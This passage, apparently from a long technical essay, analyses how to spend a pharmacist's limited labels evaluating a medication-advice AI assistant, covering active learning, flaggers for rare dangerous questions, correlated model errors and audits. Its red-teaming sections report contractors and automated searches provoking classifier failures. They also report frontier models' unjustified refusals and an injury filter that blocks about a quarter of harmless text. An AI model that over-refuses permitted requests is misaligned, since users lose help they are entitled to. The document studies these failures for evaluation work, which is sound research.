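Extra unlabelled cases can sometimes break up the star. In another of Dasgupta's examples, the data lie on a circle and the dangerous cases form a short arc, as in the interval problem. He then mixes in a small share τ of points from a second circle, placed so that every candidate rule cuts it exactly in half. The learner can find the two cuts by repeated halving, and their positions indicate where the arc lies on the first circle. The number of labels needed drops to about log(1/ε), but the learner has to draw about 1/τ unlabelled points to find any from the second circle. The medication pool might contain similarly helpful cases.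 Whether the kidneys remove a drug from the body is fairly easy to judge, and the answers could suggest which drugs become dangerous when a patient is dehydrated.

### When labels are noisy

So far in this comparison the pharmacist has never been wrong. With noisy labels, the learner also has to decide how often to ask about the same thing. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, prove that an active learner needs at least on the order of

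dη²/ε²

labels in the worst case. They compare this with the known bound for passive learning, which is

dη/ε².

Again, d is the VC dimension, and η is the error rate of the best rule in the class, which is above zero because even that rule will disagree with some noisy labels. Now ε means the extra error the developer will accept beyond η. The active bound applies when η is between 2ε and ¼, inclusive, and the learner must succeed at least half the time.

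The proof uses a problem in which nearly all inputs are copies of one common case, whose label is always the same. The remaining inputs are divided equally among d − 1 rare cases. Each rare case's label favours one answer only slightly, so the learner has to request it many times to find out which one. In the medication example, the common case stands for ordinary questions with obvious answers, and the rare cases stand for the kinds of question in the hard slice.

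Suppose 100 kinds of hard question together make up 1% of all questions, and a pharmacist answers them correctly 60% of the time. The best rule disagrees with the pharmacist's labels on 40% of hard questions, so η is 0.004. A policy that has the wrong answer for a quarter of the kinds is worse than the best rule by 0.0005, which is ε. The majority of 11 labels is right about 75% of the time, so an active learner can reach this target with about 1,100 labels, 11 for each kind. A passive learner would need about 110,000 labels to get as many on hard questions. With the constant used in the proof, the lower bound rules out success only for an active learner with about 80 labels or fewer, far below the 1,100 in this example. The formula is therefore useful for judging how the number of labels needed grows, but it is a poor guide to how many to buy.

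Suppose the developer wants an error rate within a fixed fraction c of the best possible, so that ε = cη. The active bound then becomes d/c² and the passive bound becomes d/(c²η). The active bound no longer depends on how rare the hard cases are, whereas the passive bound still doubles whenever η halves. *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives an active learning algorithm for a target of this kind. With high probability, the algorithm returns a rule whose error rate is at most 1 + c times that of the best rule in the class.

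The learner needs fewer labels in this construction only because it stops requesting them for the common case. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that the common case's label is obvious at once, so asking again would be a waste. But the learner can avoid the common case only because it can tell the cases apart before requesting labels, so the construction assumes a perfect flagger. In the interval problem, the dangerous questions look like all the others until the pharmacist labels one, and choosing which questions to label saves few labels. A developer who quotes the η² bound as a guarantee about active learning is assuming that the hard questions are easy to spot before they are labelled.

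In the method that Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford propose, the learner checks how widely the remaining candidate rules differ on each case as it arrives, and requests the label with a probability p that grows with the disagreement. It then counts that label 1/p times in training, which corrects for the cases it skipped. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, this matched ordinary training with less than a third of the labels. A simpler version, tested on five standard datasets, requested between 40% and 82% of the labels and ended with similar error rates. These reductions are useful but far from a hundredfold, presumably because few ordinary datasets consist almost entirely of one obvious case.

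Disagreement does not reliably identify the hard slice. If all the candidate rules give the same wrong answer about lithium and dehydration, p is zero and the pharmacist never sees the question. The learner can guard against this by setting a minimum probability of requesting a label for every case. The simpler version used 0.1, which on the medication pool would mean at least 100,000 labels. With 2,000 labels for a million questions, the minimum can be no higher than 0.002. In general, a learner with such a minimum is guaranteed to need at most 2/p² times as many labels as a passive one, where p is now the minimum. At 0.002 that limit is 500,000 times as many, so in theory the safeguard offers almost no protection at this budget.

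High noise can also make the structure of the problem nearly irrelevant to how many labels are needed. Hanneke and Yang show that, under one standard model of high noise, all classes with the same VC dimension need the same number of labels, up to logarithmic factors. Active learning then beats passive learning even for classes with an infinite star number, partly because their method uses few labels on cases where the answer is nearly random. Their analysis assumes an unlimited supply of unlabelled cases, and they expect the method to need a very large number of them.

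A learner can save still more labels if it doesn't have to answer every question. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, lets the learner abstain on uncertain cases for a controlled penalty, and obtains exponential savings in labels without assuming that noise is low. Suppose the pharmacist is right only 51% of the time on one kind of question. By the two-point argument for noisy labels, even a tenfold cut in the bound for that kind would take about 2,900 labels, more than the whole budget. The developer would do better to let the assistant decline such questions, provided someone else can handle them.

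### Asking for a counterexample

All these bounds assume that the learner picks a case and the expert judges it. The interval problem is hard because a single judgement on a badly chosen case reveals little. An expert who already knows of a dangerous case could name it without waiting for the learner to pick it.

*Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) gives the learner two types of query. In a LABEL query, the ordinary type, the learner submits a case and the expert labels it. In a SEARCH query, the learner submits the set of rules it is still considering, and the expert returns a case that every rule in the set gets wrong, along with the correct label. If no such case exists, the expert returns nothing.

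For the drug that is harmful in one window of pregnancy, the learner starts with the rule that the drug is always safe. The pharmacist proves the rule wrong with a question from inside the window. The learner can then find both ends of the window by repeated halving, so the number of labels needed falls from the order of 1/ε to log(1/ε). A practical example is a filter for hate speech, which a random batch of text probably doesn't contain but a web search turns up in plenty.

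The method extends to any number of windows. The learner starts with the simplest class of rules and moves to a more complex one only when a counterexample shows that the current class can't be right. To learn k intervals on a line, it needs at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches. Suppose the medication questions can be lined up so that each of the 100 kinds forms one unbroken stretch, and the developer will accept errors on 0.1% of all questions, a tenth of the slice. The learner then needs at most 110 searches. The proven limit on ordinary labels is too loose to help here, because it contains a k³ term, which equals a million. But binary search from one known example of each kind takes about ten labels for each of the 200 ends, or roughly 2,000 in all. Without searches, meeting the same target would take about 9,000 labels just to discover enough of the kinds.

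Searching for a new dangerous group of questions can be worthwhile even if it takes much longer than labelling one question. When one group in a hundred is dangerous and nothing distinguishes it from the others beforehand, the pharmacist labels about 100 questions for each new dangerous group discovered, which takes 33 hours at 20 minutes each. If the pharmacist can think of one in an afternoon by going through incident reports, the search takes about an eighth of the time.

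Searching demands more of the expert than labelling. The pharmacist has to understand what the current policy gets wrong across all kinds of cases, by studying its answers or testing it, and must know the field well enough to think of cases that nobody has shown them. The label on a counterexample also has to be correct, whereas an ordinary label may be noisy. Beygelzimer and colleagues defend the assumption of correct labels by arguing that the expert can choose an example whose label is beyond question. That is reasonable for hate speech, but it also means that experts will tend to return clear-cut cases, so searching helps more with the rarity of the hard slice than with its difficulty.

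The method's strongest assumption is that if the expert can't find a counterexample, there isn't one. The method may therefore stop after an empty search. But a real pharmacist may find nothing because they have run out of ideas. The guarantee fails for interactions the pharmacist has never heard of, which are also the ones the policy is most likely to miss. The developer should treat an empty search as weak evidence and keep some labels for cases the expert didn't choose.

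### When the policy takes several steps

An assistant that only answers questions makes one decision per case, but one that manages a patient's medicines over several weeks makes many, and each action affects what it faces next. Researchers study this setting as *imitation learning*, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. At each step the policy is in some *state*, such as a patient's current symptoms and prescriptions, and takes an action. A complete run of H steps is a *trajectory*.

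The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, trains the policy to predict the expert's action in every state of the recorded demonstrations. However, a mistake can take the policy into states the expert never visited, where it has learned nothing. Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of error at each of 20 steps. On average, it loses about 0.2 steps' worth of value if it can recover at once, but about 2 if it gets no value after its first mistake. In general, over H steps, the loss grows with H² if the policy can't recover from mistakes and with H if it can.

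Interactive methods are meant to prevent this. In DAgger, the best-known example, the policy acts on its own, and the expert then labels each state it reached with the action it should have taken. An expert who can answer questions about the policy's own mistakes would probably be more useful than recordings of the expert.

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, prove that letting the learner choose which cases are labelled makes no difference in the worst case. With |S| possible states and N trajectories of H steps each, any learner can fall short of the expert by an amount on the order of |S|H²/N, even if it can query the expert throughout. Behaviour cloning achieves this rate without queries when the expert always takes the same action in the same state.

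The proof uses rare states and fatal mistakes. Most states each occur with probability 1/(N + 1), so any one of them has about a 37% chance of never being the starting state in N runs. Any action other than the expert's sends the policy to a dead end, where it gets no reward and learns nothing more for the rest of the run. The learner therefore gets the most information by following the expert at every step, which yields the same data as recorded demonstrations. Knowing in advance where each action leads, for example from an accurate simulator, helps much more. The paper gives a method for that setting whose worst-case loss grows with H^(3/2) instead of H², because the policy can work out how to correct some of its mistakes.

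A similar result holds without the dead end, in problems where mistakes are recoverable. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) define μ as the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, so a small μ means that a mistake is easy to undo. They prove that even with μ = 1, where a wrong action loses at most one step's reward, no method can guarantee a loss below the order of H/n from n trajectories. This bound holds even in a problem with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies.

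Foster and colleagues also show that behaviour cloning matches this rate if it uses the logarithmic loss, the standard training objective for language models, and the number of candidate policies stays fixed. The H² in the earlier result came from allowing a different rule at every step, which multiplies what the policy has to learn. They find that interaction can still help in that case if μ is small, but most modern systems use the same parameters at every step, so the exception covers few of them. They caution that their assumptions may be too coarse to explain the benefits practitioners have seen from interaction.

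Both papers measure cost in whole trajectories. In the interactive version that Foster and colleagues analyse, the expert labels every state of each run, so a run of 20 steps uses 20 labels. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, charge for each labelled state instead. Their algorithm runs the current policy, picks one state at random from the run, asks the expert for the right action there and updates the policy before the next run. After N labels, its loss is at most on the order of

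μH log(B)/N,

where B is the number of candidate policies. If the learner spent the same N labels on complete demonstrations, it would get N/H of them, and the corresponding guarantee for behaviour cloning is RH log(B)/N, where R is the largest total reward a run can earn. The interactive guarantee is better by a factor of R/μ.

Interactive labels may cost more than demonstrations because the expert has to make sense of an unfamiliar situation that somebody else has created. Li and Zhang write C for the cost of an interactive label relative to one step of a demonstration. They find that interaction has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ, where R is the total number of points at stake and μ is the most that one mistake can lose. In a 20-step task worth one point a step, R is 20. C must then be well below 20 if a mistake can lose at most one point, and well below 4 if it can lose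 5. If one mistake can lose all 20, interaction has no advantage even when a label costs the same as a demonstration step. This comparison is between two upper bounds, so it doesn't show which method does better on a given task.

In tests on four simulated robots, with runs of 1,000 steps, the interactive method often matched or beat behaviour cloning while using half as many labelled states. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. The experts were trained neural networks that always chose the same action in a given state, as the theory assumes, but people are less consistent. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert's actions vary at random, the loss can fall as slowly as 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories, so halving it can take four times as many.

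Li and Zhang also combine recorded demonstrations with interactive labels. The learner first discards every policy that contradicts the demonstrations, then uses interactive labels to choose among the rest. They prove that this is never much worse than using either source alone, and they construct a problem in which it is considerably better. A medication assistant, for example, would start with records of pharmacists' past consultations and reserve new labels for situations that its own actions lead to.

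These results are compatible because the benefit of interaction depends on what the developer pays for and whether mistakes are recoverable. A developer who must pay a pharmacist to review whole consultations has little reason, in theory, to expect interaction to help. If the developer can instead ask about a single moment in each consultation, interaction may help a lot, as long as the patient can recover from the assistant's mistakes. But μ is a maximum over all states, so a single irreversible error makes it large for the entire task. If the assistant is harmless in 99% of consultations and can cause a fatal overdose in the rest, the guarantee for interactive labels is no better than if every mistake were fatal. Choosing states at random from the assistant's own runs doesn't help with rarity either, because the pharmacist is asked about dangerous moments only as often as those runs reach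 them.

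## Finding the rare hard cases

A developer who could recognise every hard question would need about 28 labels, compared with 2,840 under random sampling. Real methods for flagging hard questions miss some of them and flag many ordinary ones. Developers can base these methods on experts' rules, signs of doubt in the assistant's answers, other models' verdicts, or failures that people have reported or provoked. The most dangerous misses are questions that the assistant answers wrongly with complete confidence.

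### What an imperfect flagger is worth

Suppose a flagger has 80% recall and a false-alarm rate of 5%, so it also flags one ordinary question in twenty. In the pool of a million, it flags 8,000 of the 10,000 hard questions and 49,500 of the 990,000 ordinary ones. The share of flagged questions that are truly hard is

8,000 / (8,000 + 49,500) = 13.9%.

If the pharmacist labels 2,000 flagged questions chosen at random, about 278 will be hard, instead of 20. In general, a flag multiplies the odds that a question is hard by r/f, where r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate. Here r/f is 16, which raises the odds from 1:99 to about 1:6.

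| Recall | False-alarm rate | Questions flagged | Share truly hard | Hard questions in 2,000 labels | Hard questions left unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 57,500 | 13.9% | 278 | 2,000 |
| 100% | 5% | 59,500 | 16.8% | 336 | 0 |
| 80% | 1% | 17,900 | 44.7% | 894 | 2,000 |
| 95% | 20% | 207,500 | 4.6% | 92 | 500 |
| 24% | 5% | 51,900 | 4.6% | 92 | 7,600 |

The number of hard questions the pharmacist can label on a fixed budget depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Raising recall from 80% to 100% adds only 58 hard questions, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% adds more than 600. Recall determines what share of the hard questions is never flagged, and the pharmacist can't reach those however many flagged questions the budget covers.

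The number of kinds of hard question the pharmacist sees also depends on which fifth of the slice the flagger misses. In the earlier example of 100 equally common kinds, if the flagger catches 80% of each kind, 2,000 labels will include at least one example of about 94 kinds, compared with 18 under random sampling. If it instead catches every question of 80 kinds and none of the other 20, the pharmacist will see about 78 kinds and has no chance of seeing the 20 that the flagger misses. The second pattern is probably more realistic, because a flagger that overlooks one question about a drug will tend to overlook similar ones.

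### Rules and incident reports

The cheapest flagger is a list of rules. A pharmacist might spend a day writing them, and a computer can apply them to a million questions for almost nothing. One rule could flag any question that mentions lithium together with vomiting, diarrhoea or fever. The ten prescribing safety indicators in the NHS study by Normand and colleagues worked similarly on patient records. Rules don't depend on the assistant's confidence, so they catch confident errors as readily as hesitant ones, but only if someone anticipated that kind of question.

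A rule misses people who misspell the drug, use a brand name that isn't on the list or write "my mood tablets". It also misses every danger its author overlooked. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) discusses this problem for a system that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. It observes that designers often overlook a type of case because it is rare, and gives hatred of dwarves and of data miners as real examples.

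Incident reports can reveal kinds of hard cases that nobody anticipated. They take little effort to collect, although the pharmacist must spend time working out what went wrong. The developer can also turn a single report into a new rule by searching the pool for similar questions. But reports arrive only after release, and often after harm. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) note in *Chunky Post-Training* that model providers typically discover the full range of failures only after many different users have tried the system.

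Users can report only the errors they notice. Attenberg and colleagues point out that customers eventually notice credit-card fraud and complain, but a web page wrongly classified as harmless may never draw attention. Users may notice some bad medical advice, but someone who follows it and gets sicker three days later may blame the original illness.

Users are probably least likely to report confident errors. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, examined 3,019 confident answers from a small Apple model that runs on the user's device. They trained a classifier to separate right from wrong answers using 15 features a user could see, including length, readability and hedging. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.55, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The test covers only one small model,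 and a knowledgeable reader could still recognise a false statement from its content, but people usually ask a medication assistant about things they don't know.

### When the assistant is sure and wrong

Many systems send a case to a person when the model has low confidence in its answer. Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* gives the example of a photo that may or may not show a cat, which a person checks only if the model is uncertain. Selecting cases this way takes little extra work when the model already produces a confidence score, and it finds many errors near the boundary between two answers. But it directs labels away from confident errors, which Attenberg and colleagues call "unknown unknowns".

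A confidence score can be useless even as a rough guide. The Apple model's average confidence was 98.8%, whether or not it was right. On factual questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Pandey and colleagues also tried other signals that can be measured from a single answer, such as hedging in the model's reasoning. The best AUROC was 0.68, for answer length on school mathematics problems, but length was no better than chance on trivia.

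Repeated sampling worked better. Measuring agreement among the model's five answers to the same question gave an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematics. When the model declined to answer questions on which its samples disagreed, the share of false-premise questions it answered confidently fell from 75% to 3%. The same check on the medication pool would require generating five million answers.

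An AUROC of 0.75 is still much worse than that of the flagger in the example. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to a recall of about 24% at a 5% false-alarm rate. A flagger with those rates would give the pharmacist 92 hard questions, as in the last row of the table. Reaching 80% recall at the same false-alarm rate would require an AUROC of about 0.96.

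Comparing repeated samples can't catch an error that the model makes every time. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) lists four causes of false answers: wrong knowledge, missing knowledge or weak reasoning, too much randomness, and failure to stay faithful to the source while writing. Measures of uncertainty often detect the last three, but a model with wrong knowledge gives the wrong answer consistently and with low uncertainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports that models repeat some confident errors across different settings, even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. If an assistant has wrongly learned that people should always keep taking lithium through an illness, five sampled answers will all repeat that mistake.

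One way to look for these errors is to have experts label answers the model gives with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) groups cases by similarity and by the model's confidence. An expert labels a few cases in several groups, and the method then assigns more labels to the groups where errors turn up, while still trying others. This relies on confident errors clustering, as they would if the assistant had learned something false about one drug.

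Until the expert finds an error, the method is hardly better than random sampling. Suppose the developer sorts the medication pool into 200 groups of 5,000 questions and buys five labels in each. If the pool contains 100 dangerous questions of one kind, all in the same group, they make up 2% of that group, and five labels have about a 10% chance of including one. A thousand random labels have almost the same chance. Once the expert has found one, the next labels can go to that group, where one question in 50 is dangerous in the same way, compared with one in 10,000 across the whole pool.

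### Asking other models

A second model may correctly answer questions that the first gets wrong, so the developer can flag every question on which they disagree. Each extra model has to answer every question. Flagging disagreements helps more when the models make different mistakes.

A developer could use two flaggers, each with 80% recall and a 5% false-alarm rate, and choose questions to label from those that either one flags. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 96% of the hard questions and misses only 400. The false-alarm rate rises to almost 10%, so 2,000 labels reach about 181 hard questions instead of the 278 reached with one flagger, which may be worth accepting for the wider coverage. If both flaggers miss the same questions, the second adds nothing to recall.

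Language models share many of their mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the overlap is larger between models from the same developer and between accurate models. The models most worth consulting are therefore also the most likely to share the assistant's errors.

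*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model when models make the same errors. On its multiple-choice questions, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Disagreement among the models seems more useful for flagging questions than for picking the answer. All 15 models were wrong on only 1.6% of the questions, while the majority was wrong on 15.7%, so flagging every question with any dissent would have caught about nine in ten of the majority's errors. Some of that dissent must come from weak models guessing. Weak models also dissent on easy questions, so the developer would get many false alarms, and would still miss the questions on which all the models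 are wrong.

An AI judge is a model that reads a question, and perhaps the assistant's reply, and gives a verdict. At the prices in the Japanese study, judging every question in the pool once would cost less than the pharmacist's 2,000 labels. Unlike a list of drugs, a judge can recognise lithium under another name. But if it has learned the same falsehood as the assistant, it will approve the wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and warns that this is happening as people rely more on AI oversight.

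A developer can reduce this risk by asking the judge about the question instead of the answer. A model probably needs less knowledge to see that a question involves a sick person and a drug with a narrow safe range than to say what that person should do. The judge could therefore flag a dangerous question even if its own answer would have been wrong. It would still miss interactions that neither model has learned to associate with danger.

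### People who try to make the system fail

A developer can also pay people to look for failures. Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers to submit the addresses of web pages that classifiers for hate speech and adult content would get wrong. They estimated that if one page in a thousand contains hate speech and a classifier is right 95% of the time, someone checking pages at random would have to inspect about 20,000 to find one hateful page that the classifier missed.

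The first version paid workers a flat bonus for any error, and they mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly marked as hateful, because those were easier to find. The team then separated these errors from hateful pages marked as harmless, and paid up to 50 cents per error, with the largest bonuses for those on which the classifier was most confident. About 27% of the submissions for hate speech exposed an error, compared with 9% of pages sampled evenly across the range of confidence scores. A quarter of the errors workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had marked as harmless with complete confidence.

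*A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives such workers more help by fitting simple, readable rules to the model's confident predictions and showing people a rule to challenge. A pharmacist could challenge a rule such as "the assistant is confident whenever someone asks about a missed dose". Like the search for counterexamples in active learning, this method finds only failures that somebody can think of. Finding medical failures also takes experts, who cost far more than 50 cents.

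In 2022, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested whether training on deliberately provoked failures could make a system extremely reliable. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, chose a task that non-experts could judge. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one, and a classifier had to block any continuation that introduced an injury. The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled examples. Contractors then wrote injurious passages that the classifier would pass as safe, and the team retrained it on their successes in three rounds:

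- 1,492 examples written by hand
- 12,514 examples from automatic paraphrasing of the handwritten ones
- 4,904 examples written with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements to lower the injury score

The tool cut the average time to find a failure in the first classifier from 20 minutes to 13. By the final classifier, training had roughly doubled these times, to 44 minutes without the tool and 26 with it.

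On 100,033 fresh examples that nobody had written to fool the system, the first and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries, so the experiment did not show that the system failed less often in ordinary use. With so few misses at the start, the test could hardly have detected an improvement. Much of the reliability came from an extremely cautious threshold. The classifier blocked any continuation it rated as having more than about a 0.2% chance of injury, including about a quarter of the harmless ones. The quality of the stories barely suffered because the generator could try again, but a medication assistant that refused a quarter of harmless questions would be much less useful.

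A few months later, Redwood Research wrote in a retrospective that its first announcement had been "too positive". In about 40 minutes, a team member had found a flagrant failure: the classifier gave a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies a 0.10% chance of being injurious. The team suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors' examples, without becoming more reliable on other kinds.

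They also blamed their instructions. Contractors had to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they wrote borderline cases and reused tricks that worked. The team thought it would have been better to pay for the most flagrant failures and retrain much more often. That advice also applies to the pharmacist, who might otherwise spend hours on debatable wording and miss a fatal dosing error.

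### Automated search

Models can now do much of this searching. Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF that looks for behaviour matching a written description, such as "contradicts the user when the user is right". A model writes 360 prompts, each combining up to five random features, such as technical content or a demand for a yes-or-no answer. The system under test replies, and an AI judge scores each failure from 0 to 100. SURF then favours features from the highest-scoring prompts and repeats, usually for 5 to 15 rounds in each of 15 parallel searches. That adds up to 27,000 to 81,000 prompts, which is manageable for a model but far too many for an expert to read.

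For several frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all 75 of the search's best prompts for eliciting unjustified refusals succeeded. For Claude Opus 4.5, only 1% did. These rates cover only the search's best prompts, so they don't measure how often users see the failure. But the failures persisted when the prompts were reworded. When the team rephrased the best prompts in 20 ways and sampled 100 replies to each version, most behaviours still had average failure rates in the tens of per cent.

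*ProbeLLM* (2026) searches a tree of possible tests for recurring types of failure, and reports finding a much broader range than fixed benchmarks do. It bases its verdicts on evidence that can be checked, which matters for confident errors. SURF works well for unjustified refusals because a judge can recognise one without special knowledge. But a judge that shares the assistant's error about lithium will score the dangerous answer as correct, and the search will move away from it.

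Some failures are too rare to appear in any test of practical size. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each tested question is to produce a given behaviour, then use the largest of these probabilities to forecast what will happen with up to a thousand times as many questions. A developer can use the forecast to anticipate a failure, but somebody still has to find examples of it before an expert can label them.

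Provoked failures may differ from those in real use. A search may produce questions that nobody would ask, or answers that the assistant would almost never give. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested how realistic such situations were for AI coding agents. An AI judge compared each test session with a genuine one and chose the more realistic. It chose sessions a model had invented from scratch 29% of the time. It chose sessions that began with real work and continued under a model's direction 42% of the time, and the real sessions they came from 43% of the time.

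By this measure, starting from real material removed almost all of the difference, although the continuations came from only ten source sessions. A developer could do the same with real questions from the medication pool, changing one detail in each, such as adding a kidney problem. The edited questions would read like real ones, but this doesn't mean people ask them often, because the developer chose the detail.

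The answers are harder to get right. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (*PosteriorBench*, 2026) collected a billion replies from a small language model and picked out rare behaviours, such as profanity or an unexpected switch to Chinese. They used this true sample of each behaviour to test methods that produce it with less computation, checking whether each method covered the full range of real examples and whether it produced examples the model was unlikely to give.

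No method closely matched the real sample using little compute. Giving the model special instructions or adjusting its internal activity took little compute, but the results stayed far from the real sample and hardly improved beyond about 100,000 model runs. Training on real examples of the behaviour produced a closer match, but overtook the other methods only after about a million runs. The test used one model with 800 million parameters, 20 prompts and behaviours that a text search can detect. The researchers expect methods that fail in such a simple setting to struggle in harder ones.

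Provoked failures are therefore more useful as leads than as a sample of what users will encounter. When a search finds a wrong answer about methotrexate, the developer can look in the pool for similar real questions and send some of them to the pharmacist. If the pool contains none, the failure is probably very rare, though it may still be worth fixing if its harm weight is high enough.

### Labels for the questions nobody flagged

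The 80% flagger leaves 942,500 questions unflagged. Of these, 2,000 are hard, which is a fifth of all hard questions but only 0.21% of the unflagged ones. Labels on flagged questions provide no evidence about the unflagged ones. If every label goes to flagged questions, the developer will keep finding hard cases and may conclude that the flagger works, even if it misses an entire class of drugs.

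Some labels therefore have to go to randomly chosen unflagged questions. Random choice gives each of these questions the same chance of review, including those that all the models answer wrongly with full confidence. If the developer chose the questions with a second flagger instead, any that neither flagger caught would still have no chance of review.

This is expensive. Seeing even one hard question in the remainder with 95% probability takes

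ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0021) ≈ 1,410 random labels.

That leaves 590 labels for flagged questions, enough to find about 82 hard ones instead of 278. An audit of 300 leaves 1,700 labels, enough to find about 236 hard questions, but the audit has only a 47% chance of including a hard question that the flagger missed.

A small audit is better at detecting a flagger that has failed badly. If the flagger's true recall were 20%, the remainder would contain 8,000 hard questions, and 300 labels would have a 92% chance of including at least one. But if an audit of 300 labels finds no hard questions, almost 1% of the remainder could still be hard, which would be about 9,400 questions, more than the flagger caught. When an audit finds a hard question, the developer can search for others like it, so one label may uncover a type of hard question that appears a hundred times in the pool.

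Audits can also show where cheap labels are reliable. *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) studies evaluators who are honest about ordinary cases but biased about critical ones. In a contextual bandit, a system sees a case, chooses one of several actions and receives feedback only on that action. In the paper's version, the feedback comes from several evaluators, and with a small probability an audit also reveals whether the action was truly good.

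Without audits, the system can face the same problem as a learner whose biased labels look identical in both worlds. If two of ten evaluators advise pausing a drug and eight advise continuing, either group could be the honest one, and no method of averaging or voting can determine which. Ghasemi and Crowley state this as a theorem, but their proof has a slip. It gives the biased evaluators the same behaviour in both worlds, and in one world that behaviour matches the truth, so everyone agrees. Letting the bias differ between the worlds, as in the drug example, fixes the proof.

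Their algorithm estimates how far to trust each evaluator on each type of case. It weights all feedback by these estimates and updates them only after an audit. In a simulation with ten evaluators, two were honest, three told the truth on some cases and reversed it on others, and five approved of everything. The algorithm learned to favour the honest pair, while using the median of all ten scores did worse than taking no precautions. The algorithm didn't learn which evaluators to trust when less than about 1% of cases were audited. Its performance improved steeply as the audit rate rose to about 5%, then levelled off.

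All the data were synthetic, so the 5% is not a target for real systems. In the medication pool, 5% would be 50,000 labels. In the theory, the number of audits matters rather than their share of all cases. If the simulation ran for 5,000 rounds, as the paper's test of problem size did, 5% was only 250 audits.

The simulation was also easier than the medication problem because the cases where its evaluators were unreliable were common. Its partly honest evaluators reversed the truth on one side of a dividing line, probably in about half of all cases, so about 125 of the 250 random audits would have fallen there. The pharmacist would need about 12,500 random labels to get 125 from a slice that makes up 1% of questions. With the 80% flagger, about 900 labels on flagged questions would be enough, though they would give no information about the fifth of the slice that the flagger misses.

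## Dividing the budget among kinds of case

Once a flagger has sorted the million questions into ordinary and hard ones, the developer has to decide how many of the pharmacist's 2,000 labels each group gets. A sensible plan could give the hard questions 80 labels or 1,600, depending on the developer's goal. Suppose at first that the flagger makes no mistakes, and that the assistant answers 1% of ordinary questions and 20% of hard ones incorrectly.

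### Average error, total harm or a limit for every slice

A developer who aims for a low average error counts every wrong answer equally. The pool contains 9,900 wrong answers to ordinary questions and 2,000 to hard ones, so this developer would rather fix 2,001 harmless answers than all 2,000 dangerous ones. The best argument for using the average is that nobody has to guess how harmful an error is, since such guesses can be badly wrong. An interaction between two common drugs may look routine and still hurt more people than lithium does, because many more people take those drugs.

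A developer who aims for low total harm weights each error by how much harm it does. If an error on a hard question counts 100 times as much as an ordinary one, the assistant does about 210 points of harm per thousand questions, 200 of them from hard questions. The best argument for this aim is that leaving out the weights treats all errors as equally harmful, which few people would defend for a fatal overdose and a mistake about storage temperature. But someone has to choose the weights, and a large enough weight on hard questions can justify ignoring ordinary ones almost entirely.

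The developer could instead limit the error in every slice, for example by requiring that the assistant fail on no more than 5% of any kind of question. Nayebi's call for separate error tolerances amounts to the same thing. Such limits protect people with rare problems, no matter how much everyone else would gain from neglecting them. A pharmacist may also find it easier to name an unacceptable failure rate than to decide how many minor errors equal one overdose. But the limits don't settle what to do when the budget can't meet all of them, and one slice that the assistant can't learn could use up every label.

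These aims may conflict less than they seem to. In *Representation Matters*, Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) trained models on five datasets, each divided into two groups, and varied the mix of groups while keeping the total amount of data fixed. The average error barely changed over a wide range of mixes, but the error within each group could change considerably. A developer could therefore choose a mix that helps the worse-off group with little increase in the average error. However, the smaller group made up at least 10% of the population in every dataset, so the result may not hold for a group that makes up only 1%.

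For the medication assistant, total harm seems the best basis for dividing most of the budget, because it is the only one of these aims that counts a dangerous error as worse than a trivial one. A limit is still a useful safeguard because it guarantees some labels to a slice whose harm weight the developer has set too low.

### Measuring a failure rate

Suppose the developer wants to know how much harm the assistant does. The pharmacist labels n questions from each slice. For each slice, the developer multiplies the failure rate by the slice's share of all questions, W, and its harm weight, L, then adds up the results. Multiplying by W keeps the extra labels on hard questions from making the assistant look worse than it is.

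The precision of the total depends on how much the outcomes vary within each slice. Their *spread*, σ, is the standard deviation of the outcomes. For answers that either pass or fail, with a failure rate of p, it equals √(p(1 − p)), which is about 0.1 for the ordinary questions and 0.4 for the hard ones. The variance of the estimated total is

Σ (W·L·σ)² / n,

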